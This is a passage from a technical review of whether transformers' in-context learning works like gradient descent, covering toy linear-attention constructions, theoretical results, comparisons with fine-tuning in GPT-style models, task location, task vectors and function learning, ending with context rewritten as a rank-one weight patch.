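$$f(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

If the kernel is $\exp(x_i x)$, softmax attention computes the same sum with $\eta$ replaced by $1/\sum_i k(x_i, x)$. So one can read a softmax layer as a gradient step on a more flexible class of functions, with a step size that depends on the query and the examples.

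But statisticians have used the same formula since 1964 and call it kernel smoothing. They estimate an unknown value by averaging the known values at similar points, and they do not think of this as descending a loss. The two descriptions are equivalent for a single layer, as von Oswald and colleagues accept, so the mathematics alone cannot settle whether "gradient descent" is the right name in that case. They prefer it because it extends to deeper models, where each layer works on the errors that the previous one left.

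### From regression problems to predicting the next token

These experiments had two artificial features that language models lack. Each token contained both an input and its target, and training consisted of regression problems, so it rewarded in-context learning directly. One early experiment relaxed the first feature by placing inputs and targets in alternate tokens. A two-layer model then matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before its performance jumped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The first layer apparently learned to copy each target next to its input, so only the second layer was available for the regression.

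von Oswald and colleagues took up both features in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do, though the items were lists of numbers instead of words. In the basic version, each item $s_{t+1}$ was the previous item multiplied by a matrix $W^*$, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new random $W^*$, so good predictions required working out the matrix from the sequence so far. Their hypothesis was that ordinary training on this task installs a gradient-based algorithm in the forward pass, which fits a linear model $\Phi$ by reducing

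$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

They call this sum the mesa-objective and the algorithm a mesa-optimizer, to stress that training produced it. This usage is looser than the 2019 definition, which requires a search through options.

Two propositions show that a transformer could do this. Proposition 1 extends the earlier construction so that one linear attention layer performs a gradient step on $L_t$ at every position at once. Stacking such layers works less well than before because each position can use only earlier ones. The errors passed to the next layer therefore come from models fitted to different amounts of data. Proposition 2 gives an alternative for deep models, in which most layers multiply the current item by an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix and a single gradient step at the end produces the prediction.

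The worked example shows how this differs from repeated gradient descent. The curvature is the sum of the squared inputs, $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so the early layers need to turn the query 3 into $3/5 = 0.6$. The last layer multiplies this by the sum of the products of inputs and targets, which is 10, to get 6. If the early layers approach 0.6 with the simplest iterative method and a step of 0.1, they produce 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525. Multiplied by 10, these give 3.0, 4.5 and 5.25, the same predictions as gradient descent after one, two and three steps. In gradient descent, however, each layer improves the prediction, while here the early layers only transform the query and the last layer computes the prediction from it. Because the outputs are identical, the only way to tell which method a model uses is to examine its activations.

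In single-layer models, the trained weights implemented Proposition 1 almost exactly. In models with six layers of linear attention, the researchers found that they could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention operation with 16 numbers and lose hardly any performance. This shows that training had found an orderly solution, though they acknowledged that the compressed algorithm was hard to interpret and did not correspond exactly to Proposition 2.

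They therefore probed the activations. A linear probe predicted the next item more accurately with each layer, as expected if the model were descending a loss step by step. This is weak evidence, because any other method of gradually improving the prediction would give the same result. They used a second, more specific probe to look for the current item multiplied by the inverse of the curvature matrix, the intermediate quantity in Proposition 2. This also became easier to read with depth. The researchers concluded that the models both lower the loss and transform the inputs to make the loss easier to lower.

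The same signs appeared in complete transformers, with softmax, feed-forward networks and layer normalization. Probes of the first layer recovered the previous item from the current position almost perfectly, which suggests that the layer binds neighbouring items into pairs. When the model received only part of each item, it needed a longer history to predict well, and the probes could recover the previous four items. Seven-layer models had almost the same error as seven steps of Proposition 2. The researchers had tuned those steps to predict well, not to imitate the transformer, so they had not built in the agreement.

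Softmax also mattered less than the earlier experiments suggested. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. From the second layer on, this made little difference as long as each item was a long enough list of numbers. Replacing the first layer did not work, which fits its different job of copying.

### A mistake the theory predicts

The most persuasive result may be a brief rise in error. Von Oswald and colleagues took the same frozen models, which they had trained on sequences, and gave them ordinary regression problems with inputs and targets in alternate positions. The models had never trained on such problems, but with more examples their error rose briefly and then fell.

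The error rises early on because the transformers pair every item with the one before it. In the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the true examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the final 3 is the new input. A model that pairs all neighbours will also learn from (2, 2) and (4, 3), where the "target" is really the next input. The best slope for all four pairs is $26/25 = 1.04$, so the prediction is about 3.1 instead of 6. A conventional least-squares program given the same false pairs showed the same early rise. Adding a trained separator token after each example improved the transformers' performance considerably.

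Language models also sometimes get worse before they get better, and the researchers suggest that false pairs could be one cause. A similar curve in a much larger model would need to be interpreted separately, as would the other evidence from pretrained language models. But in the small models, the theory accounts for a specific failure on a task that wasn't used in training. We would not expect that failure if the models only loosely resembled gradient descent.

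The researchers also turned the hypothesis into a new component, the mesa-layer. If ordinary layers approach a least-squares solution gradually, a layer that computes the solution outright should do the work of many. For keys $k$ and values $v$, it uses

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

and returns $\hat\Phi_t q_t$. The last term discourages large entries in $\Phi$. With $1/\lambda = 1$, the two examples from before give a slope of $10/(5 + 1)$, or about 1.67, and a prediction of 5.0 for the input 3. As $1/\lambda$ goes to zero, the prediction approaches 6.

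The layer does not have to solve this problem from scratch at each position. In one dimension it can keep a running number $r$, which starts at $\lambda$, and update it for each new key by

$$r \leftarrow r - \frac{(rk)^2}{1 + k^2 r}$$

If $r$ starts at 1, the keys 1 and 2 reduce it to $1/2$ and then to $1/6$, the factor required for the solution. But each update depends on the previous one, so training cannot process all positions in parallel as it can with ordinary attention.

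A single mesa-layer outperformed six layers of linear attention, and the best model in the study had two layers, softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer. Standard transformers approached its performance as they got deeper. Von Oswald and colleagues count this as further support for their hypothesis. The results confirm that solving least squares is a good way to predict these sequences. But they are weaker evidence about how ordinary attention layers work than the weights and probes are, because a component designed for least squares would do well on such data whatever those layers were doing.

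### When training reaches the gradient step

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified conditions under which training provably finds a gradient step, whereas experiments can only show that it did so in the cases tried. They studied one layer of linear attention that learns to predict noiseless sequences of the form $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$. To simplify the mathematics, they let $W$ act on each coordinate separately, changing its phase but not its size.

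Zheng and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the coordinates of the first item, $x_1$, are independent, come from the same distribution, average zero and do not take extreme values too often. Under this assumption, training converges to the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which the layer predicts by taking one gradient step from zero on the in-context squared error. An earlier proof reached a similar conclusion, but only by forcing the weight matrices to stay diagonal throughout training. Under the theorem's assumption, the matrices stay diagonal without being forced.

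The theorem assumes that the initial weights already have the pattern of the construction and are wrong only in scale. It shows that training keeps this pattern and finds the right step size, but not that the pattern emerges from random weights. In simulations, training from random initial weights did produce diagonal matrices and the same predictions, although the step size could differ between coordinates.

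Zheng and colleagues also proved that if every sequence starts with the same item, a list of ones, training generally does not lead the model to implement plain gradient descent. In simulations, the weight matrices kept strong diagonals but also developed nonzero entries off the diagonal, which corresponds roughly to gradient descent on transformed inputs. So the algorithm in the forward pass depends on the training data as well as on the architecture and the loss.

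The other limit applies when training does reach the gradient step. Suppose the coordinates of $x_1$ follow a normal distribution. Even after long training sequences and with a long context to read, the ratio of the layer's prediction to the correct value is then on average $1/5$. The reason is that a single gradient step needs a different size for each sequence. For a coordinate that starts at $x_{1j}$, the right size is $1/x_{1j}^2$, but the weights fix one size for all sequences. Overshooting on a sequence with large numbers is so costly that training settles on a small step, which for a variance of $\sigma^2$ is

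$$\frac{E[x_{1j}^4]}{E[x_{1j}^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

If instead every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size $c$, the right step is always $1/c^2$ and the layer learns to predict perfectly. A trained model may therefore implement the proposition's algorithm exactly and still be bad at its task.

### Rival descriptions

Plain gradient descent still accurately describes mainly single linear layers. Several other methods could describe deeper models, and some of them give the same answer on a single problem. The table compares six methods on the worked example and two changed versions of it, all for the input 3. The gradient steps are still of size 0.1. The Bayesian method averages over all slopes, assuming beforehand that the slope is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and that the targets contain noise of variance 1.

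| Method | Examples (1, 2), (2, 4) | Larger inputs: (2, 4), (4, 8) | New slope: (1, −1), (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 3.00 | 12.00 | −1.50 |
| Two gradient steps | 4.50 | 0.00 | −2.25 |
| Least squares | 6.00 | 6.00 | −3.00 |
| Bayesian average | 5.00 | 5.71 | −2.50 |
| Softmax average of targets | 3.91 | 7.99 | −1.95 |
| Slope of 2 memorized in training | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
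| Correct answer | 6.00 | 6.00 | −3.00 |

Least squares and memorization look the same in the first column. Testing with a new slope reveals memorization, and testing with larger inputs reveals a fixed step size, which is why the tests outside the training range were so useful.

Second-order methods are the closest alternatives to gradient descent. They use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The best known is Newton's method, which reaches the least-squares solution in one exact step when the loss is a squared error. The difficulty is computing the inverse of the curvature, which is $1/5$ in the worked example. One version of Newton's method approximates this inverse by repeating $r \leftarrow r(2 - 5r)$. Starting from $r = 0.1$, it gives predictions of 3.0, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98, while gradient descent gives 3.0, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. The predictions match for two steps and then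 differ because Newton's method squares the relative error at each step, while gradient descent only halves it. An experiment can therefore distinguish the methods by measuring how fast the error falls with depth, but shallow models are of little use for this.

Zheng and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that multi-layer attention models can carry out higher-order methods such as Newton's. This only partly changes the earlier picture, because GD++ already contains the beginning of an approximate matrix inverse, and the algorithm in Proposition 2 approximates a full Newton step, even though its last operation is a gradient step. Deep models on these tasks are better described as iterative least-squares solvers that use curvature, with plain gradient descent as the one-layer case.

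Nearest-neighbour retrieval is a more distinct alternative. Some transformers contain pairs of attention operations called induction heads, which look for an earlier item similar to the current one and predict whatever followed it. This method relies on softmax being sharply selective, and it needs far more examples as the items get longer, because close matches become rare. Least squares avoids this problem if the number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the items. Von Oswald and colleagues used this difference to tell the two methods apart. The later layers of their model worked almost as well with linear attention as with softmax, which should not happen if the model depends on finding close matches. However, the first step of an induction head, which joins each item to its predecessor, is the same as the binding in their theory.

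Bayesian inference is a different kind of alternative explanation, because it specifies the best answer but not how to compute it. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their in-context algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable model under the correct prior. A network that reaches that answer by least squares is doing Bayesian inference by that method, so the two descriptions are compatible. Akyürek and colleagues found that their models resembled different algorithms depending on depth and on the noise in the data, and that wide and deep models approached the Bayesian answer.

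The gradient-step and Bayesian accounts differ when a model is too limited to compute the best answer. The sequences of Zheng and colleagues contain no noise, so anyone who knew how they were generated could divide $x_2$ by $x_1$, coordinate by coordinate, and predict everything after that perfectly. The trained layer's predictions are on average a fifth of the correct size. The gradient-step account correctly describes this behavior, while the Bayesian account describes only what the layer should ideally predict.

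The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts also make different predictions when the training tasks have little variety, and here the Bayesian account does better. In a control experiment, von Oswald and colleagues used the same matrix $W^*$ for every sequence, so there was nothing left to infer from the context. Even a single linear attention layer predicted far better than a gradient step could, and deeper models had very low error from early in the sequence. The weights no longer resembled the construction, and the probes found little trace of the quantities in Proposition 2. This fits the Bayesian account, because someone already certain of the matrix has no reason to estimate it. The architecture and type of loss were the same as before, and the activations still changed quickly, but with no variation between sequences to adapt to, the researchers found no evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

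## What has been shown about large language models

The small transformers in the last section were trained on regression problems. Language models are trained on text, and it is still unsettled whether the result carries over to them. Narnoli and Surdeanu wrote in *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) that we do not yet know how in-context learning works. But research since 2022 has undermined the boldest claim, that reading examples amounts to fine-tuning the model. It also suggests that examples partly identify a task the model already knows and partly teach it something new.

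*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two hypotheses. The weaker is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that this also holds for the weights a model gets from training on ordinary text. The toy results support the weaker hypothesis, and the best-known case for the stronger one came from a study of two GPT-style models.

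### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that large language models are "meta-optimizers". On their account, a model computes "meta-gradients" as it reads the examples in its prompt, and attention applies them to the model, so in-context learning would be implicit fine-tuning.

Their argument starts from the same correspondence as the toy construction. A gradient descent update to a linear layer adds $\sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$ to its output for a new input $x$, where $x_i$ is the layer's input on training example $i$ and $e_i$ is the error signal at its output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. This sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues read the correspondence in reverse. They leave out softmax and separate what attention takes from the examples from what it takes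 from the rest of the prompt:

$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{rest}} v_s\,(k_s \cdot q) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = (W_{\text{zero-shot}} + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

For instance, if an example has key 2 and value 3 and the query is 5, attention adds $3 \times (2 \times 5) = 30$ to the output. Raising a weight by $3 \times 2 = 6$ would also add 30 when that weight is multiplied by the query.

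The algebra is correct for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights that learns nothing from examples. In gradient descent, $e_i$ depends on how far the output was from a target, whereas $v_i$ in the reversed equation is whatever the value matrix produces. One can always write down a loss whose gradient equals the amount added, so the equation cannot show that the layer reduces the error on the examples. The claim about the toy construction was stronger, because its values were the errors of a particular linear model and training had to find the weights that produced them.

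### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also compared the two processes in real models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They used six classification tasks: three on sentiment in reviews (SST2, SST5 and MR), one on whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), one on news topics (AGNews) and one on whether one statement follows from another (CB). They either put up to 32 examples in each model's context or fine-tuned the model on the same examples.

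To make the comparison fairer, they restricted the fine-tuning to the key and value matrices, used the same text format as the prompts, and took one step per example in the order of the prompt. They then listed four properties that in-context learning shares with this procedure: both perform gradient descent, use the same information, take the examples in the same order and act on attention. The first restates the identity, and the other three largely follow from the fine-tuning setup, so only the measurements could count as independent evidence.

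Fine-tuning and in-context examples led to quite different accuracies. On SST2, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in context. On AGNews, the figures were 46.3%, 65.3% and 79.2%. If reading the examples is implicit fine-tuning, it is much more effective than the explicit fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used.

They put more weight on a measure of overlap. Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. A method that is nearly always right will agree with almost any other method's correct answers, so these figures should be compared with in-context learning's overall accuracy. In the smaller model, overlap was slightly below accuracy on SST2 (91.8% against 92.7%) and Subj (87.2% against 90.0%), but well above it on SST5 (66.7% against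 45.0%). However, the items that a weak method can correct are probably easy ones that most methods would get right.

Dai and colleagues also measured how each attention layer's output changed when the model was given examples and how it changed after fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. When the models were given examples, their attention within the query text was also closer to the fine-tuned model's than to the original's. In the smaller model, the similarity was 0.442 to the fine-tuned model and 0.338 to the original.

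These scores are above chance but far below the near-perfect match in the one-layer toy models. They also have a less interesting explanation. Two changes that both help a model classify reviews should resemble each other more than either resembles noise, whatever produced them.

Dai and colleagues offered further support for the view that attention is gradient descent. They added a momentum-like running total of earlier values to attention and trained a 350-million-weight model with it. The model's average accuracy on six in-context tasks was 54.7%, against 51.9% for a standard model. The design may be useful, but as they point out, it strengthens attention's bias towards recent tokens, which other work had already found helpful. The improvement could therefore have occurred even if attention is not gradient descent.

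### Untrained models score as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a fault in the main measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each layer's output to length 1 before calculating how much it changed. Suppose the original output is $z$, and two unrelated processes add random vectors $r$ and $r'$. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to $z$. If both are $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$, each new output has length $2\lVert z\rVert$, and the scaled changes point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. Their cosine similarity is

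$$\frac{(r - z)\cdot(r' - z)}{\lVert r - z\rVert\,\lVert r' - z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert \cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The two processes share only their starting point, yet they score higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. They also corrected the second measure so that it compared changes in attention instead of attention itself.

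They then ran the same tests on an untrained model. Such a model cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows to fine-tuning must come from the architecture or the measure.

| Similarity to fine-tuning | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
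| Attention patterns, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention patterns, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model equals or beats the trained one on four of the five tasks, so these scores cannot support a claim about something the model learned. The results for attention patterns are mixed, with the trained model scoring clearly higher on three tasks. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, which is too strong for attention patterns.

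Deutch and colleagues also point out an obstacle they call layer causality. Fine-tuning calculates the error at the last layer and passes it backward, so the update to an early layer depends on all the later ones. In a forward pass, the early layers have finished before the later ones start. A forward pass therefore cannot reproduce ordinary fine-tuning of its own layers one by one. It could in principle simulate the training of a smaller transformer, as Panigrahi and colleagues had shown, but Deutch and colleagues knew of no evidence that real models do this.

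A variant of gradient descent avoids the obstacle by having each layer predict the next token and updating that layer only on its own error. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and the average similarity of changes in attention patterns from 0.267 to 0.336. The scores are still low, and the variant's larger updates may account for part of the increase. Deutch and colleagues tested one model, and four of their six tasks involved sentiment or subjectivity, so their results do not rule out a looser connection between in-context learning and gradient descent.

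None of this counts against the toy results, because "gradient descent" means something different there. In von Oswald and colleagues' models, the gradient is that of a small function held in the activations, and a layer can calculate it without anything from later layers. Dai and colleagues meant the gradient of the whole transformer with respect to its own weights. For the same reason, the toy results never supported Dai and colleagues' claim.

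### Changing the order of the examples

In another test, Shen and colleagues reasoned that if in-context learning and gradient descent are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Language models, however, often give different answers when the same examples appear in a different order.

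Shen and colleagues measured this with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights. They presented eight AGNews examples in ten orders and recorded how much the next-token probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more with in-context learning than with batch gradient descent or two common variants of it, stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

Deutch and colleagues replied that processing the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, removes the conflict with batch gradient descent. For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$ that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and two conflicting examples, (1, 2) and (1, 4). A batch step moves $w$ to 0.6 in either order. Separate steps move it to 0.2 and then 0.58, or, in the reverse order, to 0.4 and then 0.56. The theory of small transformers also allows for sensitivity to order. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes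 studies in which each position can use information only from earlier ones, as in a language model. The construction then performs an online form of gradient descent, which need not converge on the best solution. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not every gradient-based method. The finding that in-context learning is more sensitive to order than the two variants is evidence against those particular procedures.

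Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's predictions with examples in context to its predictions after fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped much less between the two methods than between in-context runs with reordered examples. But fine-tuned versions of the model with different learning rates and training lengths also had little overlap with each other. The low overlap between fine-tuning and in-context learning is therefore weaker evidence that the two methods differ than it first appears.

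The finding that fine-tuning needs many more examples than in-context learning is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST2. It needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a model could score below 50% on a task with two labels. They suggest that in-context learning works so well with a few examples because the model recognises the task and uses what it already knows about it.

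Their argument from the weights is less convincing. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates used for the activations. In rotated coordinates, a layer could do the same computation with hardly any zeros.

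### Examples that locate a task

Task location, in which the examples only identify a task that the model already knows, could explain why a model appears to learn a task so quickly. Suppose a model learned 1,000 tasks in training that each label sentences "yes" or "no", and a wrong task agrees with a given example half of the time by chance. Each example then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong tasks, so ten examples leave about one wrong task. With a million tasks, it would take about twenty examples.

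Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, give a general version of this argument. They assume that the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and prove that under mild conditions a model with frozen weights can learn one of these tasks from a limited number of examples. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying the task than learning it. This conclusion depends on their assumption about the text and does not cover tasks outside the mixture.

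Experiments with random labels provide more direct evidence. Min and colleagues (2022), whose result Dherin and colleagues summarize, replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance did not fall dramatically. A method that learned only by fitting the examples should fail here. If reviews are labeled positive or negative at random, their contributions to the gradient cancel on average, leaving only noise. But the examples still show the kind of text, the format and the possible labels, which may be enough for a model that can already classify reviews.

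Recall of training data may also contribute to in-context learning. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding examples to a prompt usually brings out more memorized training data, and that examples without labels do so most effectively. When in-context learning outperformed zero-shot prompting, performance correlated very strongly with the amount of memorized data, whether the prompt had few examples or many. This correlation does not show that recall caused the improvement, but it makes gains on public datasets weak evidence of learning.

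Narnoli and Surdeanu's results show how much performance on a task can depend on earlier training. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B the same examples as two simple classifiers that had no other knowledge of the task. On the film reviews in SST2, GPT-4o-mini got 92% right with one example and 92% with thirty, while the classifiers rose from 68% to 73 or 74%. The extra examples did not measurably improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, evidently because it could already judge film reviews.

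### Tasks as vectors

If examples locate a task, the activations might contain a record of that task. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues reported such a record, which they called a "task vector", and Todd and colleagues reported one they called a "function vector". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the shared idea. Researchers run a model on a prompt with a few examples and extract a single vector that summarizes the task. They then insert this vector into the activations while the model processes a new input without any examples. If the model performs the task, the vector contained enough information to replace the examples.

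This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers change the activations and observe a change in the output. It fits both task location, where the vector selects an ability that the weights supply, and learning. In the worked regression example, one gradient step gave a slope of 1.0, which would also be a compact summary of the examples that could be applied to a new input. The existence of a vector therefore doesn't show whether the model located the task or learned it. A more informative test is whether the vector can represent a task that was absent from training.

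*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on mixtures of tasks. It distinguishes two modes of inference and relates both to the geometry of task vectors. In the first, the model estimates which of its training tasks fits the context and retrieves it. In the second, it solves a task whose hidden parameters lie outside the range it trained on. The paper also finds that for an artificial language with long-range bracket structure, no compact summary of the context is possible, and the usual task-vector methods fail.

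There is also evidence that one language model can contain separate parts for recognising a task and for learning it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) identifies a group of attention operations that specialises in each. The recognition group moves the activations towards the region that represents the task's possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The learning group then rotates them within that region towards the correct label. Yang and colleagues disabled each group and altered the inputs, and found that each group contributes independently. This division could explain why random labels do limited damage, since the recognition group could still function with them. On this view, both sides of the argument over whether in-context learning is location or learning are partly right.

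### Learning what training did not supply

Locating a task learned in training cannot by itself explain a model's success on a rule that did not exist when it was trained. Brown and colleagues' tests with made-up words and garbled spellings were early examples, but newer studies have better controls.

de Wynter tested four language models on nine families of formal tasks, which involve exact rules about strings of symbols, with up to 100 examples per prompt. The study took account of memorization, prompt wording and differences between the examples and the test items, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples, and the differences between models shrank. If the examples only identified a known task, one would expect the gains to stop once the task was clear, as they did with film reviews. Slow identification among many similar tasks could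 also produce a gradual rise, so the shape of the curve is suggestive rather than decisive.

Numerical functions make a cleaner test, because researchers can generate new ones. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) used functions drawn from Gaussian processes. These are probability distributions over functions, in which a kernel sets how closely the outputs at two inputs tend to agree. Some functions were smooth and others jagged, and they had one to four input variables. Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights received up to 49 noisy input-output pairs as text, then predicted the output for a new input.

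Akata and colleagues compared the models with two references. One was a nearest-neighbour rule, which returns the output of the closest example. The other was Gaussian-process regression with the kernel that had generated the data. It predicts

$$\hat f(x) = k_*^{\top}\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, y$$

where $y$ lists the examples' outputs, $k_*$ their similarities to the new input, $K$ their similarities to one another, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. One gradient step in the kernel version of the toy theory predicts $\eta\, k_*^{\top} y$, so the difference is that an inverse matrix replaces the fixed step size. This matters when examples repeat each other. Suppose two almost identical examples have the output 4, a third, unrelated to them, has the output 1, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the new input. A simple weighted average counts the duplicate twice and predicts 3. Gaussian-process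 regression with very little noise treats the pair as one example and predicts 2.5.

The language models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression and well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models had lower errors than the smallest model and performed about equally well. For functions that varied quickly, the models had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression after a few examples. No method can beat the optimal predictor on average, so either Gaussian-process regression was not optimal in those cases or the models' lower errors were due to chance.

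This is good evidence that the models get new information from the context, since they cannot have stored functions that did not exist. Defenders of task location can still say, and it seems right, that the models locate a general skill, fitting curves to numbers, and apply it to the examples. But that skill is itself a way of learning, so they have to give up the claim that nothing new is learned.

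The experiment does not show which method the models use. They beat a nearest-neighbour rule, so they are not just copying the closest value, but several other methods could also beat that rule, including kernel smoothing, which a single softmax attention operation can perform. A model can also perform well without having learned a general procedure. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that transformers trained on in-context least squares fail when the distribution of prompts changes. It treats this as a sign of memorization, because real least squares would still work. But gradient descent with a fixed step also fails on inputs larger than those it was tuned for. The failure is therefore evidence that the model is not running least squares, but it could still be running an algorithm that works on a narrower range of inputs.

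The frozen weights also influence what a model learns from its examples. Akata and colleagues found that the models' predictions were most probable under jagged kernels. Part of this result is an artefact, since predictions from a smooth Gaussian process were also more probable under a jagged kernel. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights on smooth functions, which shifted the models' bias towards smoothness. So training can change how a model generalizes from a context, as well as which facts it can recall.

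For ordinary text, the evidence on the method is still contradictory. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that the three language models agreed slightly more with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression, a simple classifier that gradient descent can train. But they had chosen the examples by their similarity to the test item, which is already much of what a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Agreement with both classifiers was high when the examples closely resembled the test item and lower when they did not. Narnoli and Surdeanu also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2025) that points the other way, finding that rare examples influence language models more than common ones. This is expected if the models learn from their errors, since a surprising example produces a larger error and a larger gradient step. But a Bayesian learner would also respond more strongly to surprising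 evidence, so the effect does not single out gradient descent.

### What is established

In familiar text classification tasks, models such as GPT-4o-mini can depend almost entirely on what they learned in training, while the examples indicate what the user wants. Current models, including Qwen-3 with 8 to 32 billion weights, learn new numerical functions and formal rules from the context. How much models rely on training also varies among text tasks. In a test of recognising offensive language, where labels depend more on the annotators' conventions, GPT-4o-mini improved from 58% with one example to 74% with thirty.

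The case for implicit fine-tuning relied mainly on tests of models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six classification tasks, and it failed when the results were compared with those from an untrained model. The narrower possibility that some layers of a language model perform gradient steps on a small function held in the activations remains open, because neither the comparisons with fine-tuning nor error curves test it. In the toy models, the convincing evidence came from matching trained weights to a known algorithm and finding that algorithm's intermediate quantities in the activations. No comparable result exists yet for language models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that experiments on in-context learning often reach contradictory conclusions because they are sensitive to their settings, so a finding about one model and one kind of task may not apply to others.

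## Whether weights and activations are two separate levels

The timescale criterion needs a boundary between slow weights and fast activations, whatever algorithm the activations carry out. The boundary is easy to find in a deployed model, because the weights are frozen while the activations change. It is less clear that it matters to what the model computes. For any context, one can calculate a weight change that would have had the same effect on the next token, and some models store what they read in a form that works like weights.

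### A context rewritten as a change of weights

Earlier text reaches a layer's feed-forward network only through attention's output. Dherin and colleagues used this to show that a context has the same effect as a small change to the feed-forward network's first weight matrix, $W$.

Let $a$ be attention's output at the current token without the context, and $a_C$ its output with the context. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying its input by $W$, so with the context it computes $Wa_C$. To get the same numbers from $a$, we need a patch $\Delta W$ with

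$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta W\, a = W(a_C - a)$$

As long as $a$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because multiplying this by $a$ produces $a^{\top}a$, which cancels the denominator. Everything after the first matrix receives the same numbers as before, so the output is the same too.

Suppose $W$ has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and attention's output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. With the context, the network computes $W(1, 1) = (3, 1)$. The context changes attention's output by (0, 1), which $W$ turns into (2, 1). The patch therefore has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the patched matrix has rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). The patched matrix also gives (3, 1) when applied to (1, 0), the output without the context.

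This patch has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here (1, 0). It changes only how the network responds to inputs along $a$, so for the input (0, 1), the old and new matrices both return (2, 1). Other patches would also work, since any numbers in the second column would be multiplied by zero. Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

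The patch depends on the current token as well as on the context. If attention's output at another token is (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it, the first patch has no effect there, and the result is (2, 1) instead of the correct (3, 1). That token needs a different patch, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

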